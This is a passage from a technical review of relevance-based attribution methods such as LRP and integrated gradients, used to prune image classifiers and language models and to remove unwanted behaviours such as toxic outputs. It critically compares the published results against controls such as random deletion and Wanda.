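| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |

AttnLRP was far better than activation at finding rows the model can do without, although a model with a perplexity of 830 is still badly damaged. Integrated gradients did better still. Eswar and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two perplexities, which is largest for AttnLRP, but the model is useless whether its perplexity is one million or eight million. The last column is more informative, because the two rankings that barely changed between samples were the worst at finding dispensable rows, which shows that a ranking can be stable without being correct.

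One of their controls casts doubt on AttnLRP's choice of individual rows. They removed the same number of rows from each layer as AttnLRP did, but picked the rows within each layer at random. Perplexity was then 459, lower than with AttnLRP's own rows. For integrated gradients, the same change raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301. So on this model, AttnLRP seems to have removed rows from the right layers without choosing the right rows within them. This objection does not apply to the results of Dreyer and colleagues, who ranked filters within one layer at a time.

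In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues scored rows by the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and here the choice of rows did matter. Zeroing the top rows made models refuse harmful requests, while zeroing random rows from the same layers did not. AttnLRP and integrated gradients shared only a small fraction of their top rows, but zeroing either set led to refusals. High scores can therefore identify a group of rows whose removal is enough to cause refusal, but not necessarily the only such group.

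In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons in LLaMA2-7B that serve a particular language. They computed AttnLRP relevance for MLP neurons and selected those whose relevance in one language was concentrated in a few extreme values, rather than those with the highest relevance. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37 to 22 percent, while zeroing the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 36 percent. Zeroing neurons selected by how often they are active had almost no effect.

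However, the neurons were not very specific to their language. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons also lowered the English score from 46 to 35 percent, about as much as zeroing the English neurons did. The method failed for Chinese, where accuracy fell from 34.7 to 33.1 percent when the selected neurons were zeroed and to 31.7 percent when random ones were. Le and Li nevertheless write that their method beats the random baseline throughout.

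*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares AttnLRP with expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines, on four grammar tasks and four arithmetic tasks. The score reflects how well the top-ranked units preserve the model's behaviour. For MLP neurons, AttnLRP scored higher on all eight tasks. On arithmetic with weekdays, for example, it scored 1.74, compared with 1.34 for expected gradients and 0.26 for random neurons. When the units were attention heads and entire MLPs, AttnLRP scored higher only on addition, with 1.19 compared with 1.18.

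## Pruning image classifiers by relevance

If relevance measures importance, deleting the least relevant units should harm a network least. To test this by pruning, an experimenter averages each unit's relevance over a set of reference samples, deletes the units with the lowest averages and measures the smaller network's accuracy. This accuracy is measured on a whole task, such as telling cats from dogs, while most tests in the previous section removed the most relevant units first and assessed the effect on one prediction at a time. Pruning also has a practical purpose, because a smaller network needs less memory and computation.

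### The procedure and its rivals

In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) proposed relevance as a criterion for pruning convolutional networks. They run LRP on a few labelled images, using the α1β0-rule in every layer. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 at the correct class instead of the logit. A filter's score is its relevance summed over all positions and averaged over the images.

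Yeom and colleagues rank all the filters in a network together by relevance. In large image classifiers, they delete the lowest-ranked 5 percent of the original filters, along with their connections, and retrain the network if there is enough data. Then they recompute the relevances in the smaller network and delete the next 5 percent.

Ranking filters from all layers together requires scores that are comparable between layers. With a starting relevance of 1, the relevances in each layer add up to 1, apart from what the biases absorb. Yeom and colleagues see this as an advantage over other criteria, which need a separate normalisation in each layer. Without that normalisation, pruning with some of them removed so many filters in one place that it cut the connection between input and output. But conserving relevance also favours narrow layers. If 64 filters share the relevance in one layer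 and 512 in another, the average filter in the narrow layer scores eight times as high, so a common ranking leads to pruning mostly from the wide layer. This protects bottlenecks whether or not their individual filters matter.

The comparison includes three rivals. Weight size ranks filters by the norm of their weights and needs no reference samples. The gradient criterion uses the size of the gradient. The Taylor criterion is a first-order estimate of how much the loss $L$, the error that training minimises, would change without the unit:

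$$\left| a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

Slightly earlier, in 2018, Yu and colleagues introduced NISP (neuron importance score propagation), which also passes importance scores backwards for pruning, starting from the responses just before the classification layer. Yeom and colleagues write that NISP differs from their method because it prunes layer by layer and does not compare importance across the whole network.

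### Toy networks

Yeom and colleagues first tried the four criteria on artificial problems in which a network must separate points in a plane. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They deleted 1,000 of the 3,000 neurons at once, without retraining, and repeated the experiment 50 times for each number of reference samples, from 1 to 200 per class. The table shows the percent accuracy on the training data. Where it gives two numbers, the first is for 5 reference samples per class and the second for 100.

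| Problem | Unpruned | Relevance | Weight size | Taylor | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-moons | 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.6 | 84.7 / 94.8 | 86.1 / 93.5 |
| Two circles | 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 97.1 | 87.2 / 97.0 | 82.2 / 90.9 |
| Four classes | 95.0 | 91.9 / 91.3 | 91.0 | 77.3 / 84.8 | 68.0 / 82.7 |

Five samples per class were enough for pruning by relevance to outperform every other method. With one sample per class, its accuracy fell to between 63 and 85 percent, and pruning by weight size did better on all three problems. On new points with heavy noise added, relevance did best on two problems, and weight size did best on the half-moons.

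These networks are very large for problems with two inputs, so even a rough criterion can do well. Weight size, which is computed without any samples, came within three percentage points of relevance. A comparison with random deletion would help, but Yeom and colleagues did not include one.

The Taylor criterion's poor results are odd, because it is similar to relevance under the basic rule. In a ReLU network, the basic rule multiplies the activation by the gradient of the logit, while the Taylor criterion uses the gradient of the loss. The loss gradient is small when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class. With two classes, it is proportional to one minus that probability, so a sample with a probability of 60 percent counts 40 times as much as one with 99 percent. When there are few reference samples, one or two uncertain ones could therefore determine the ranking.

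Another explanation, from Yeom and colleagues, is that gradients jump when a ReLU crosses its threshold, while relevance under α1β0 changes smoothly. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because their relevance scores differ from the Taylor criterion in both the backward rule and the starting value.

### Similar accuracy from different neurons

Relevance and weight size preserve accuracy about equally well, but Yeom and colleagues found that they select largely different neurons to delete first and to keep longest. With ten reference samples per class, the first 250 neurons to be deleted under each criterion overlapped by 0.2, 3 and 10 percent, depending on the problem. The 250 neurons kept longest overlapped by 8, 9 and 23 percent. Two random groups of 250 out of 3,000 would share about 8 percent, so the overlap was mostly close to chance, and sometimes below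 it for the neurons deleted first.

The groups overlap more when all 1,000 deleted neurons are compared. On one of the problems the overlap was 42 percent, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Relevance and weight size still each deleted 576 neurons that the other kept, so together they marked 1,576 of the 3,000 neurons as dispensable, though the network may not be able to lose all of them at once. A network of this kind has many different groups of neurons that it can spare, and finding one such group is little evidence that its neurons are less important than the rest.

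Relevance had more in common with the Taylor criterion, which was much worse at preserving accuracy. The sets of 250 neurons that each would prune last overlapped by 31 to 39 percent.

### Do the same neurons rank highest each time?

The worst-case formula of Binder and colleagues guarantees stable averages only for very large numbers of reference samples, but results from the toy networks are more encouraging. Yeom and colleagues compared all 1,225 pairs among their 50 repetitions, again with ten samples per class. The 250 most relevant neurons were almost the same every time, with an overlap of 0.93 to 0.94. The overlap was 0.64 to 0.76 for the gradient criterion and about 0.5 for the Taylor criterion. At the bottom of the ranking, the three criteria were similarly consistent, with overlaps of roughly 0.8 to 0.95. They therefore differ in how consistently they choose which neurons to keep,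 which probably explains why accuracy after Taylor pruning varied so much.

A single reference sample per class is too few. The top 250 selected with one sample shared only 16 to 70 percent of their members with the top 250 selected with ten, whereas five samples gave an overlap of about 90 percent.

The order of the whole ranking looks much less stable. The average rank correlation between repetitions was only about 0.15 for relevance, and no higher for the Taylor and gradient criteria. Yeom and colleagues attribute this to minor local changes in the order, but the low correlation is hard to reconcile with the overlaps. If both refer to the same ranking of 3,000 neurons, the two stable groups at the ends would alone produce a correlation of nearly 0.4, even with the other 2,500 neurons in random order. So the correlation may understate the agreement. Still, the overlaps only establish which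 neurons belong to the top group. They are no evidence that the neuron in 40th place matters more than the one in 140th.

As with the row rankings in language models, a ranking can be repeatable without being correct. Ranking by weight size, for example, always gives the same order because it doesn't use the reference samples.

### Image classifiers with retraining

For the larger tests, Yeom and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet, adapted them to smaller image datasets, then pruned them in steps of 5 percent, retraining after each step. In the ResNets, they first merged batch normalisation into the convolutions. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

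| Network and task | Filters removed | Unpruned | Relevance | Weight size | Taylor | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 85.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.2 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 93.1 |
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 90.6 |
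| VGG-16, cats and dogs | 60% | 99.4 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flowers | 70% | 82.3 | 74.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 70.5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.3 | 93.1 |

Relevance performs best throughout, by five to six points on two of the ResNet-50 tasks but by at most 2.5 points on VGG-16. Small gaps are expected because retraining lets the remaining filters compensate for the deleted ones. The result then depends partly on how much capacity is left and less on which filters were deleted.

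On CIFAR-10, all four pruned networks did better than the unpruned one. Accuracy also rose on Event 8 and Oxford Flowers until about 30 percent of the filters had been removed. Yeom and colleagues suggest that pruning removes filters for ImageNet classes that do not occur in the new task.

Removing the same number of filters can leave networks of different sizes. On Scene 15, the ResNet-50 pruned by relevance had 13 percent more parameters than the one pruned by the Taylor criterion and needed 23 percent more computation per image. Pruning by relevance or weight size removes more filters from the upper layers than pruning by the Taylor or gradient criteria. Some of relevance's five-point accuracy lead over Taylor could come from the larger remaining network. This objection does not apply to the comparison with weight size, which left a larger, slower network that was still five points less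 accurate than the one pruned by relevance.

### Pruning without retraining

Retraining blurs the question of which filters mattered, so the experiments without it are better evidence about relevance. Yeom and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random, took ten images of each, and deleted all outputs for other classes. They then pruned the network for this smaller task and averaged over 20 random choices of classes. These are the largest leads that relevance had over each rival at any pruning rate, in percentage points of accuracy:

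| Lead over | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 9.6 | 61.8 | 51.8 |
| Gradient | 28.0 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Weight size | 27.1 | 48.3 | 30.2 |

Each figure comes from the pruning rate at which relevance had its largest lead over the other criterion, so the typical lead is smaller. The leads are still far larger than with retraining, but they apply only to pruning convolutional filters. In the fully connected layers of VGG-16, accuracy hardly changed no matter how many neurons were removed, so those layers are not very useful for comparing criteria.

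Yeom and colleagues also pruned four networks to tell cats from dogs, using ten images of each animal. When they pruned by relevance, accuracy stayed close to 100 percent over most of the pruning range, but it fell considerably with the other criteria. On three harder pairs drawn from aircraft, birds and cars, the networks could lose fewer filters, but relevance still allowed the most pruning and weight size came second.

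In two of the 20 repetitions with VGG-16 on cats and dogs, accuracy suddenly dropped when about half the filters had been removed, then recovered as more were removed. Yeom and colleagues investigated this at length but did not find the cause. The recovery shows that some of the filters removed later were harming the half-pruned network's predictions. A filter's effect can therefore change sign when others are removed, and a score computed on the intact network cannot reflect that.

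### Choosing the rule for pruning

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, asked whether α1β0 is the right rule for pruning. They divided each network into four groups of layers and searched for the combination of rules that best preserved accuracy over 20 pruning rates, from 0 to 95 percent. They also searched over whether to prune first the filters with the most negative relevance or those with relevance closest to zero. As before, the task was to distinguish three ImageNet classes using ten images of each.

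The table gives accuracy as a fraction, averaged over all pruning rates. The vision transformer is ViT-B-16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and units | Tuned LRP | α1β0 | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation, filters | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
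| ResNet-50, filters | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Vision transformer, units of linear layers | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Vision transformer, attention heads | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

On all four convolutional networks, α1β0 clearly beats random deletion, a control the earlier study lacked, and a better choice of rule improves on α1β0. For ResNet-50, tuned LRP could delete 45 percent of the filters before accuracy fell below 95 percent of its original value, compared with 27 percent for α1β0, 15 percent for integrated gradients and 5 percent for random deletion. Hatefi and colleagues seem to have tuned the rules and measured performance on the same validation images, which would slightly inflate the tuned version's results. This hardly matters for the convolutional networks because the best setting was so simple, using the ε-rule in practically every layer.

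They set $\varepsilon$ to one millionth, so in a ReLU network these scores are almost exactly the activation times the gradient of the logit, which is the Taylor criterion with the logit in place of the loss. If this quantity prunes better than α1β0, the Taylor criterion probably failed in the earlier experiments less because of jumps in the gradient than because of the loss, the normalisation or the way of averaging. A comparison that changed only one of these at a time would show which mattered.

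The best results came from deleting filters with relevance near zero first and keeping those with strongly negative relevance. A filter that detects cats may have negative relevance for "corgi" in a picture of a corgi, but deleting it still changes the output. If relevance is averaged across images before the absolute value is taken, a filter that supports one class and opposes another can be deleted first because its positive and negative scores cancel, even though it may be what distinguishes the two classes.

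### Neurons and heads in a vision transformer

Hatefi and colleagues count 46,080 units in the transformer's linear layers. Given the dimensions of ViT-B-16, about four fifths of these are neurons in the strict sense, since they come just after the non-linearity in an MLP, and the rest are outputs of the second weight matrix. For this model, the best combination of rules used a different rule in almost every group of layers, but using the ε-rule throughout came close with 0.83.

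The frozen-attention variant of LRP and AttnLRP differ in how they treat the attention weights, but this made almost no difference for pruning these units. Changing the softmax rule shifted the score by about 0.006, while changing the rule in the lowest quarter of the layers shifted it by about 0.1. This is weak evidence that neuron rankings in transformers don't depend much on the softmax rule, since it comes from one image model with three classes.

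The α1β0 rule prunes filters well, but it did slightly worse than random deletion when used to prune attention heads in a different architecture.

Producing good heatmaps is also not a safe basis for choosing a pruning rule. The combination of rules that Achtibat and colleagues had recommended for heatmaps of this transformer scored 0.75 on the linear layers, below both the ε-rule and α1β0. The best rules for pruning, in turn, produced noisier and less faithful heatmaps. Hatefi and colleagues suspect that the ε-rule does better inside the network because less noise has built up there, and because summing over a filter's positions averages some of it out.

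How many units can be removed from a network without noticeably reducing its accuracy depends heavily on the task. When ResNet-18 or VGG-16 had to distinguish all 1,000 ImageNet classes, deleting more than a few percent of the filters noticeably reduced accuracy, while the vision transformer could lose about 20 percent of its units. Most filters that look dispensable for three classes therefore help distinguish the other 997, and a low average relevance depends as much on the reference samples as on the filter.

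### Scoring once or after every step

Yeom and colleagues recomputed relevance after every step in the large classifiers, while Hatefi and colleagues computed it once and deleted filters in that order. This could matter for redundant neurons, such as the pair in the second section that both have relevance 0 under the basic rule. Deleting by a single ranking removes both, while recomputing relevance after the first deletion keeps the other neuron. This works only if the steps are small enough, because with steps of 5 percent, both neurons could be deleted in the same step.

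In *An Accuracy-Aware Extension to LRP-Based Pruning for CNNs*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025) compared the two procedures on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 30 reference images per class and five repetitions. They also tested their own extension, which checks accuracy during pruning. The table again shows accuracy averaged over the pruning rates.

| Network | Scored once | Scored after every step | With accuracy check | Weight size |
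|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.864 | 0.429 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 0.698 | 0.752 | 0.839 | 0.394 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.850 | 0.439 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.870 | 0.362 |

Rescoring the filters after every pruning step helped on both versions of VGG-16 and slightly hurt both ResNets. Yasui and colleagues attribute the harm to a feedback loop. When pruning makes the network worse at recognizing one class, less relevance flows back from that class's output. The filters used to recognize the class then rank lower, so the next step removes them and the network gets even worse at recognizing it. Eventually the network may assign every image to the other class.

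Suppose filter A holds 10 percent of the relevance on cat pictures and none on dog pictures, and filter B the reverse. With logits of 10 for both animals, each filter has an average relevance of 0.5 across the two classes. If pruning lowers the dog logit to 4, filter B's average falls to 0.2, although it still holds 10 percent of the relevance on dog pictures. If the backward pass instead starts from 1, as Yeom and colleagues recommend, both averages stay at 0.05 when the dog logit falls. Yasui and colleagues did not compare the two starting values, so it is unclear how much of the problem starting from 1 would solve.

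They chose to monitor accuracy instead. After each step they compute the harmonic mean of the class accuracies $A_c$ over the $|C|$ classes:

$$A = \frac{|C|}{\sum_{c} 1/A_c}$$

$A$ falls when the classes' accuracies move further apart, even if their average stays the same. Two classes at 90 percent accuracy give 0.90, while 100 and 80 percent give 0.89, and 100 and 0 percent give 0. If $A$ drops after a pruning step, they undo the step and try again with half as many filters. If even a single deletion lowers $A$, they try deleting up to ten of the least relevant filters one at a time and delete the one that leaves $A$ highest.

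In two VGG-16 runs, the check raised the average accuracy of whichever class was doing worse at each pruning rate from between 0.40 and 0.49 to about 0.8. The methods ranked in the same order on chest X-rays, where the network had to recognise pneumonia.

When Yasui and colleagues added the same check to pruning by weight size, that method's score on VGG-16 rose from 0.429 to 0.812, and the lead of relevance over weight size shrank from 0.32 to 0.05. The check is a form of ablation, since it deletes filters and measures the result. With this check, a crude ranking does nearly as well as relevance, so relevance seems to be most useful when no one measures the effect of each deletion.

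### Measuring the effect of each deletion

One can also drop the ranking by relevance altogether. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, work from the output layer back towards the input and cut each neuron's outgoing connections in turn. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the correct class before the cut and $p^*_j(x)$ the probability after it, neuron $j$'s effect over $M$ images is

$$\xi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \frac{p^*_j(x) - p(x)}{p(x)}.$$

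They keep the neuron if cutting it lowers this probability on average and a statistical test finds a significant change for at least one class. Otherwise they delete it immediately, so that they test each later neuron on the already pruned network. They remove the remaining neurons last, ranked by their effect.

The next table compares the average accuracy (in percent) of this method and others over all pruning rates, without retraining. ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10 images, and the other two networks classified images from ten ImageNet classes.

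| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SWAP | 72.1 | 80.3 | 68.1 |
| Same effect, ranked once | 49.5 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| LRP | 65.6 | 18.2 | 36.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 44.0 |
| Conductance | 61.5 | 22.4 | 48.1 |
| Internal influence | 55.2 | 29.1 | 49.3 |
| Weight size | 26.0 | 24.0 | 40.1 |
| Random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 34.2 |

C-SWAP allows much heavier pruning than LRP. On ResNet-18 it removed up to half of the parameters without losing accuracy. But the comparison is uneven, because C-SWAP measures neurons' effects again as the network shrinks, while LRP ranks them only once. When Bauvin and colleagues ranked neurons just once by their measured effect, most of the advantage disappeared, and LRP did considerably better than this single ranking on ResNet-18. This result is surprising if single ablations are the true measure of importance,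 and redundant neurons may explain it.

LRP scores below random on ResNet-50, which contradicts the result of Hatefi and colleagues. The difference may come from how units were deleted. Bauvin and colleagues physically remove neurons, whereas earlier studies of LRP mostly set them to zero. In a network with skip connections, layers whose outputs are added together must have the same width, so removing one filter also removes the corresponding filters in the other layers, however relevant they are. Integrated gradients, conductance and internal influence also scored below random on this network, so the problem is not specific to LRP. The two studies also used different numbers of classes, and Bauvin and colleagues counted deleted parameters instead of filters.

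C-SWAP is slower than LRP. It took about 50 minutes for a layer of 2,048 neurons, whereas LRP scores every layer in a single backward pass per reference sample.

### The upper end of the ranking

All of these experiments remove the least relevant units first, which limits what they can show about the most relevant ones. Suppose two rankings of ten filters put the lowest six in the same order and the other four in opposite orders. They produce the same networks, with the same accuracy, at every pruning rate up to 60 percent. Beyond that the networks differ, but they may barely work. In the three-class tests of Hatefi and colleagues, the convolutional networks had lost a twentieth of their accuracy by the time 26 to 45 percent of their filters were removed. The order among the upper half therefore affects the score only in networks that are already damaged.

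A good pruning curve supports only the claim that units with low relevance are dispensable as a group for the task in question. Those units may still have mattered in the intact network, since a deleted filter may have shared a function with one that was kept. The curve also doesn't show that the most relevant filter matters more than the tenth most relevant. Testing that ranking requires deleting highly relevant units while the rest of the network is still intact, as Dreyer and colleagues did for single predictions.

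## Removing attention heads and weights from language models

In language models, researchers applied relevance to attention heads before they applied it to neurons. An attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 heads, eight in each of its six layers.

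### Attention heads in translation models

Voita and colleagues ran LRP from the logit of the predicted word and added up the relevances of all the numbers in each head's output. They normalised these sums within each layer, so the scores rank heads only against others in the same layer. They then averaged the normalised scores over all the words the model generated for a set of test sentences.

In every layer a few heads were far more relevant than the rest, and most of these had a recognisable role. Some almost always attended to the word just before or after the current one. Others linked verbs to their subjects or objects. In the first layer of every model, the most relevant head by far attended to rare words. It spread its attention widely, whereas most highly relevant heads concentrated theirs on one word, so attention weights alone would not have shown its importance.

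To find out which heads the model could do without, they multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big)$$

During training each gate varies randomly between 0 and 1, and by the end almost all are either fully open or fully closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. In the main experiments Voita and colleagues kept the decoder, which generates the translation, fixed so that it could not compensate for the deleted heads.

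On the English–Russian part of WMT, a standard translation dataset, the model needed only 10 of its 48 encoder heads to stay within 0.15 points of its original BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On film subtitles, 4 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points. With gates on the decoder's heads as well, the WMT model kept 75 of 144 heads with no loss (29.62, compared with 29.6 for the full model), and with 26 heads it scored 28.90.

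Voita and colleagues didn't use LRP to choose which heads to delete. The evidence that relevance reflects importance is that heads with high relevance tended to have one of the recognisable roles, and heads with these roles were the last to be deleted. When 17 encoder heads were left, every role still had at least one head. But this evidence concerns kinds of heads, and the paper doesn't report how well an individual head's relevance predicts when it is deleted. Some roles also moved to other heads during the extra training, so a surviving head may have had a different role when LRP scored it.

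A direct test would delete heads in order of relevance without retraining. This worked with tuned rules in the vision transformer of the previous section, but deletion by α1β0 relevance did slightly worse than random deletion. Such results are only about heads. Voita and colleagues deleted none of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer of the translation model.

Later studies have often tested heads by intervening on them. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used an attribution method to separate heads that retrieve information from the prompt from heads that store facts, then altered attention weights to see how the answers changed. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* masks each head on a small set of reasoning problems and uses the resulting drop in performance to decide which weights to prune, which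 requires no backward pass.

### The relevance of a single weight

In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) used LRP to choose what to delete. They scored attention heads, MLP neurons and single weights, using the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and AttnLRP for the attention layers. They cite Voita and colleagues as an earlier example of pruning with LRP, although Voita and colleagues used gates to choose what to delete.

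They scored a neuron by its average relevance, as in the earlier pruning studies, and a weight by the message that passes through it:

$$R_{w_{jk}} = R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k$$

A neuron's relevance is therefore the sum of the relevances of its outgoing weights. In the small network of the first section, neuron $p$ has a relevance of 1, and its two outgoing weights have relevances of 2 and −1. Removing only the second weight silences the inhibitory neuron and raises the output from 6 to 7. Removing $p$ entirely lowers the output from 6 to 5.

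### Deleting half of the weights

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues first used relevance for compression. Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights that feed one unit, and they deleted the half of each row with the smallest absolute relevance, without retraining the model. The reference samples were 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a corpus of web text, and they repeated the experiment with three random draws.

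They compared this with deleting the smallest weights and with Wanda, the criterion of weight size times input size, which needs only forward passes. Over all reference tokens $t$, Wanda's score for a weight is

$$|w_{jk}|\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t a_j(t)^2}$$

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better), followed by the average accuracy in percent on seven language tasks.

| Ranking by | TinyLlama | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
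|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.98 / 48.7 | 5.48 / 59.7 | 6.13 / 63.9 |
| LRP | 11.85 / 44.7 | 7.14 / 54.7 | 9.82 / 55.2 |
| Wanda | 11.52 / 45.5 | 6.94 / 55.9 | 9.86 / 57.1 |
| Weight size | 24.42 / 41.4 | 16.13 / 51.3 | 206.82 / 38.8 |

LRP is far better than weight size, but Wanda slightly outperforms LRP in five of their six comparisons. In the sixth, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B, the difference is smaller than the standard error.

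The near tie is less surprising if one writes out what LRP computes within a row. All the weights in a row feed the same unit $k$, so for any one token they share the factor $c_k = R_k/z_k$, and ranking them by absolute relevance is the same as ranking them by $|a_j w_{jk}|$. For a single token this is exactly Wanda's ranking. The two methods differ only in how they combine tokens, because LRP adds up signed values:

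$$\Big|\,w_{jk} \sum_t a_j(t)\,c_k(t)\,\Big|$$

This can help or hurt. Suppose two weights of 1 feed a unit that matters for the prediction at one token ($c_k = 1$) and not at another ($c_k = 0$). If the first weight's input is active only at the first token and the second's only at the second, Wanda scores both weights 1, while LRP scores them 1 and 0. But if $c_k$ is 1 at one token and −1 at the other, a weight whose input is active at both gets a relevance of zero, although the unit uses it each time. Deleting within rows also avoids comparing weights that feed different units, which the backward pass should be best at.

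In the experiments of Eswar and colleagues, Wanda was the worst of four rankings at finding dispensable rows. It seems to be good at choosing between the inputs of one unit but very poor at choosing between units.

LRP also needs more data than Wanda. Its scores varied considerably between samples, while Wanda's barely changed even when computed from a single passage. With 8,192 reference samples, LRP reached a perplexity of 11.35 on TinyLlama, better than Wanda's 11.52 with 128. Wanda's official code ran out of memory above 1,024 samples, so there is no comparison at 8,192. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report that LRP takes about 5 seconds per sample and Wanda about 1 second. At those rates, the better LRP result would take more than 11 hours and Wanda's about 2 minutes. LRP also needed about 60 GB of memory for one passage, compared with 5 GB for Wanda.

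Deleting half of the weights is a fairly mild test. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares Wanda with SparseGPT, a method that also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. On Llama-2-7B, Wanda's perplexity was 6.92 and SparseGPT's was 7.00 with half of the weights deleted, but 77 and 28 at 70 percent, and 2,226 and 119 at 80 percent. Some of that gap comes from the adjustment rather than the ranking. Still, methods that look equal at 50 percent can differ greatly when more weights are deleted, and Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that performance already fell steeply at 60 percent. The tie between LRP and Wanda therefore doesn't show that they agree about the most important weights.

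### Extracting the part needed for one task

Researchers can use the same procedure to look for the part of a model that is necessary for a single task, by taking all the reference samples from that task. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues did this for indirect object identification, in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used a small model, OPT with 125 million parameters, and six sets of 128 such sentences. They deleted the least relevant units step by step and recorded accuracy on the task. A ranking is better if more units can be deleted before accuracy starts to fall.

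They compared LRP with Wanda, the gradient and, for neurons, the activation. The outcome depended on the kind of unit and on which units competed with each other:

| Units deleted | Result |
|---|---|
| Weights, ranked within each row | Wanda best |
| Weights, each method with its better way of ranking | LRP best, ranked across all layers |
| MLP neurons | LRP best |
| Attention heads | All methods poor, and Wanda cannot score heads |

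This fits the calculation above. When weights are compared across the whole network, the factor $c_k$ differs between them, and LRP uses information that Wanda leaves out. The neuron result bears most directly on whether relevance measures importance, because it concerns units after the non-linearity and LRP did better than the activation there. However, it comes from one small model and one task. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues suggest that the result for heads was poor because all of OPT's heads work together on this task, but they did not test this.

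They call the remaining part a circuit. It is a fixed set of parameters for the whole task, whereas most work on circuits traces activations through the model on particular inputs. Other sets of parameters might also be enough for the task, as in the toy networks of the previous section. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* searches for a small circuit directly by learning masks for everything from whole blocks down to single neurons, much as Voita and colleagues learned gates for heads. This requires a training run, unlike LRP, but the paper reports more compact circuits than earlier methods found.

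### Removing unwanted behaviour

In their third use of relevance, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues turned to the other end of the ranking and deleted units that are highly relevant to something the model should stop doing. They averaged relevance over prompts that trigger the behaviour and over 128 ordinary web texts, and took the difference:

$$R^{\text{diff}} = R^{\text{general}} - R^{\text{unwanted}}$$

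Pruning removes the units with the lowest values first. A neuron with a relevance of 6 for toxic text and 5 for ordinary text gets $5 - 6 = -1$, so it is removed after a neuron with 3 and 0.1, which gets $-2.9$. The subtraction protects neurons that the model also needs for ordinary text, but only if the two averages are on the same scale. Suppose the backward pass starts from the logit, and toxic continuations have logits of 20 while ordinary ones have logits of 10. A neuron that receives a tenth of the relevance in both cases then gets $1 - 2 = -1$ and looks toxic.

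The toxicity experiment used 93 prompts to which OPT gave a response scoring at least 0.9 on Perspective, an automatic toxicity rating from 0 to 1. Deleting the 100 MLP neurons that LRP ranked first, about 0.3 percent of the total, clearly lowered the average toxicity of the responses and left perplexity on Wikipedia text about the same. The effect varied a lot between prompts. Deleting neurons chosen by Wanda or by the gradient worked less well.

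This is evidence about the neurons at the top of the ranking. But the same 93 prompts were used to choose the neurons and to measure the effect, and they were selected as extreme cases. Few responses score above 0.9, so almost any change that makes the model write something else will lower the average. The weaker results for Wanda and the gradient suggest that the choice of neurons matters, but showing how much would require new prompts and a comparison with 100 random neurons. Eswar and colleagues did include a random control in their refusal experiment, where the effect depended on which rows were chosen.

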